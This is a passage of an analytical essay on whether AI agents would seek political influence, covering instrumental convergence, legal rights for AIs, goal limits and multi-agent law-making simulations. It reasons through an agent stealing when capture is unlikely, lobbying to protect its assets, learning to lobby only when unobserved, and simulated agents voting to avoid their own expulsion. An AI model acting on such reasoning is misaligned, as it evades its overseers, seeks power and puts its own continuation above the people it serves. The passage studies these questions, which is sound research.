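| Agent that can use any type except one | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that can use only one type | 33% | 50% |

The agent that is easy to please chooses influence because it needs to prevent only one outcome, while the agent that is hard to please chooses money because it needs to bring about a particular outcome. Predicting which option a random agent will probably choose therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

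More generally, if the agent gives the four batteries different values, influence is better when the two middle values add up to more than the highest and lowest do. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this happens exactly half the time. Even someone who knew that distribution would therefore have only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether influence is better.

Tarsney concludes that we may learn little from convergence about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful cannot control everything and seeking power is risky. He adds that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, and that he has given no reason to think real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

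He also leaves open how often one agent's power comes at another's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept any topping that one of them suggested, each has the power to choose the pizza. Political influence is seldom like this. The two sides in a vote on a tax, for example, cannot both win. An agent that sought political influence would therefore often create opponents, making it harder to gain.

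The natural reply to Tarsney is that people usually know something about an agent's goals. If a company tells an agent to run a mine for thirty years, an observer can judge whether a friendly minister would be more useful than extra cash. This reply preserves many predictions but makes the argument much less general. The observer needs to know about the agent's goal, its assets and the local politics, as would anyone predicting whether a human mine owner would seek a patron.

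### Legal rights as a substitute for influence

Some people who favour legal rights for AI agents think these rights would remove most of the motive for conflict. An agent that could own property and enforce contracts might do better by trading than by stealing, even if it cared nothing for human welfare. A stock example in this literature is an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paper clips made. If it were about as capable as a person, theft or fraud would put it at risk of being shut down and making no more paper clips, but with legal rights it could buy a factory instead.

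Suppose the agent could steal $30 million, with a 40 percent chance that people would catch it, take the money and shut it down. If the law allows it to trade, it can also earn $100 million over its lifetime. It then gets $100 million if it stays honest and an average of $78 million (60 percent of $130 million) if it steals. If the law forbids it to trade, honesty earns it nothing and theft earns it $18 million on average. The right to trade therefore makes honesty the better choice.

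Supporters of this reasoning accept that an agent whose final goal is to violate other people's property rights will steal no matter what rights it has, though they expect few agents to have such goals. They also accept that carelessly designed rights could permit serious harm, and they want AI agents to have a limited set of rights rather than complete freedom.

The case for rights also depends on catching thieves. If the chance of capture in the example falls below about 23 percent, the agent gains more from theft than from honesty, even though it has the right to trade. A very capable agent might be that hard to catch. Human law enforcement also relies on most people wanting to follow the rules, so the police can watch the minority who don't. In a society of agents that obeyed only when they gained from it, someone would also have to watch the police, since they would be such agents too.

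In a related argument, Salib and Goldstein say that if AIs have no legal rights, they and humans are like players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, as with Guriev and Sonin's two oligarchs. If AIs could own property and make contracts, the two sides could trade repeatedly, and either side would lose the benefits of future trade if it attacked.

Even if legal rights reduced theft and violence, they might give an AI agent more reason to turn to politics. Once the law recognises the agent as an owner, a legislature can tax its property or withdraw that recognition, so the agent has a reason to defend its legal status. The rights would last only as long as judges, officials and voters upheld them. England's Jews had the right to sue their debtors until Edward I found it more profitable to expel them. In the model by Diermeier and colleagues, owners protect one another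 because each fears that his own property will be seized next, but human owners might not see the seizure of an AI's property as a threat to their own.

Other AI agents might be better allies. An agent that expects newer systems to overtake it has a reason to support rules that protect weaker owners, and such rules could protect humans too. But it has this reason only if it expects the newer systems to keep following the rules after they no longer need them.

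Secure rights would also leave AI agents with something to gain from politics. An agent whose assets were secure could still lobby for state contracts or subsidies, and in Sonin's model, the richest owners even prefer courts that work badly. Legal rights might therefore lead some agents that would otherwise steal to lobby instead. Most people would consider that an improvement, but it would not keep AI agents out of politics.

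### Goals with built-in limits

Designers could try to give an agent a goal that makes political influence useless or unacceptable to it. They might limit how much the agent tries to achieve, how long it has, or which methods it may use.

Limiting how much money an agent wants removes its motive to gain more, but not its motive to protect what it has. Suppose an agent has $11 million and its only goal is to build a hospital that costs $10 million. It has no reason to lobby for subsidies, because it already has enough. But if there is a 2 percent chance that the state will seize the money before the hospital opens, the agent can raise its chance of success by spending the spare million on lobbying against seizure. Since the hospital is its only goal, it will do so even if this reduces the risk only slightly.

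A short deadline works better, as with the agent that had money to earn by Friday. But companies will also want agents for long tasks, such as running factories or managing pension funds. People could divide a long task into short ones and make the important decisions themselves, though a company that did this might lose business to a competitor that left everything to its agent.

A rule that the agent must act lawfully forbids bribery but allows it to recommend lobbying or buying a newspaper, both of which are legal for companies. To keep an agent out of politics, designers would have to prohibit political action specifically. They would also have to decide whether the ban covers giving political advice to a human director.

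How well a restriction on lobbying works also depends on its form. If the agent's goal treats lobbying as equivalent to losing $1 million, it will lobby whenever it expects to gain more than that. Under an absolute ban, it won't lobby however much it expects to gain, but it might still look for actions that have the same effect and that the ban doesn't mention.

Designers can't yet be sure of giving an agent the goal they choose. They usually train it by rewarding behaviour they approve of, and it may learn a different goal that would have earned the same rewards. If they penalise an agent whenever they see it lobbying, it might learn not to lobby, or to lobby only when nobody is watching. They could instead try to keep the agent ignorant of politics, but that would be hard because language models learn from enormous collections of text that include a great deal about politics.

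These limits are a good answer to the claim that every capable agent would seek influence, because a designer could build one that has no reason to. They are a weaker answer to the claim that many would, because that depends on how well training works and whether companies want such limits.

### Simulations of agents with property and laws

Researchers have begun to study groups of language-model agents that hold property under rules the agents can change. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes the most detailed of these experiments, in which five agents share a simulated fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. If it catches less, it draws on its savings, and if these run out, it leaves the game for good.

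After each catch, the agents can propose laws as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move wealth between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or expel a member. The agents preview the law's effects before they vote. If a majority approves the law, it runs automatically in later rounds.

Rehm ran the experiment with eight language models from four companies. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving in 75 percent of runs with the power to make laws and 52.5 percent of runs without it. Given the number of comparisons he made, this difference could be due to chance. When the fishery could not feed all five agents, the group survived intact in 2.5 percent of runs with that power and in none without it.

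The agents used their votes to protect themselves. They often proposed laws that would expel whoever met some general condition, and the preview sometimes showed that the law would expel the agent that proposed it. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for their own proposal if it would expel them than if it would expel another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own proposals 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent and 3 percent of the time when it named the proposer.

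The result suggests that agents will use political power they already have to save themselves. It does not show that they would try to acquire it, because Rehm gave every agent a vote. He also didn't make some agents richer than others in his main comparisons, which varied the supply of fish, how laws passed, how much the agents reasoned before acting, and whether the group started with a treasury of 100 units.

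With the treasury, agents almost stopped proposing to expel one another, and in ten of the forty runs all five members survived to the end, even though the fishery alone could not have fed them. They had to pass laws to spend the money, so they used politics to share wealth rather than to remove a competitor.

In *LLM Economist* (2025), agents used political power for gain. Each tax year, the agents elect one of themselves to set taxes after each candidate publishes a tax plan. In one run with three workers, two kept electing each other. Their utility, a measure of how well off they were, stayed at around $8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 percent lower. But the two won because they outnumbered the third, so the run is weak evidence about what wealth can buy. The researchers had also made running for office part of the task.

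*Law in Silico* (2025) simulates a company with a more familiar motive for lobbying, which is to maximise its profit and capital. The company employs three labourers and can cut their wages or demand overtime. A language model also operates the legal system, which can revise the law in response to events. The researchers compared several versions, including one that began with no laws and one in which going to court was expensive. These comparisons measure how well the law protects the workers, and they don't show whether the company would try to influence the legislators if it could.

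*AgentCity* (2026) describes a larger system in which agents would write laws for their own economy, but it contains only preregistered hypotheses and no results. Its agents could make laws about particular tasks but could not change the procedural rules. A rich agent therefore could not change how laws are made, which is the power that would protect its wealth most reliably.

Economic simulations are generally still small, according to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), and many have only two agents and a fixed way of interacting. Some of their results support the premise that agents recognise useful strategies and act on them. Agents with competing profit goals divided markets and colluded without an explicit agreement, and in a further experiment it took strict enforcement of the rules to curb this. However, collusion is a way to make money, and the agents did not have to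 understand politics to discover it.

None of these experiments tests whether richer agents seek more political influence. The unauthorised actions by AI agents reported in 2026 are not evidence that they do, because an agent can break into a computer or evade a restriction without trying to influence a state's decisions.

A direct test would give agents different final goals and randomly assigned amounts of money. A separate legislature could take some of that money, and agents could pay to lobby it, though nobody would tell them to. If the argument is right, agents with more money and a higher risk of seizure should lobby more, whatever their goals. If they lobbied just as much when their money was safe, gain would be the more likely motive.

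Researchers would have to repeat such a test with many different instructions. When Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them, changing one sentence in the prompt could move their approval from 2.5 to 91 percent. Language models have also learned from many descriptions of human lobbyists, so an agent that lobbied might be imitating them rather than working out that influence would protect its money.
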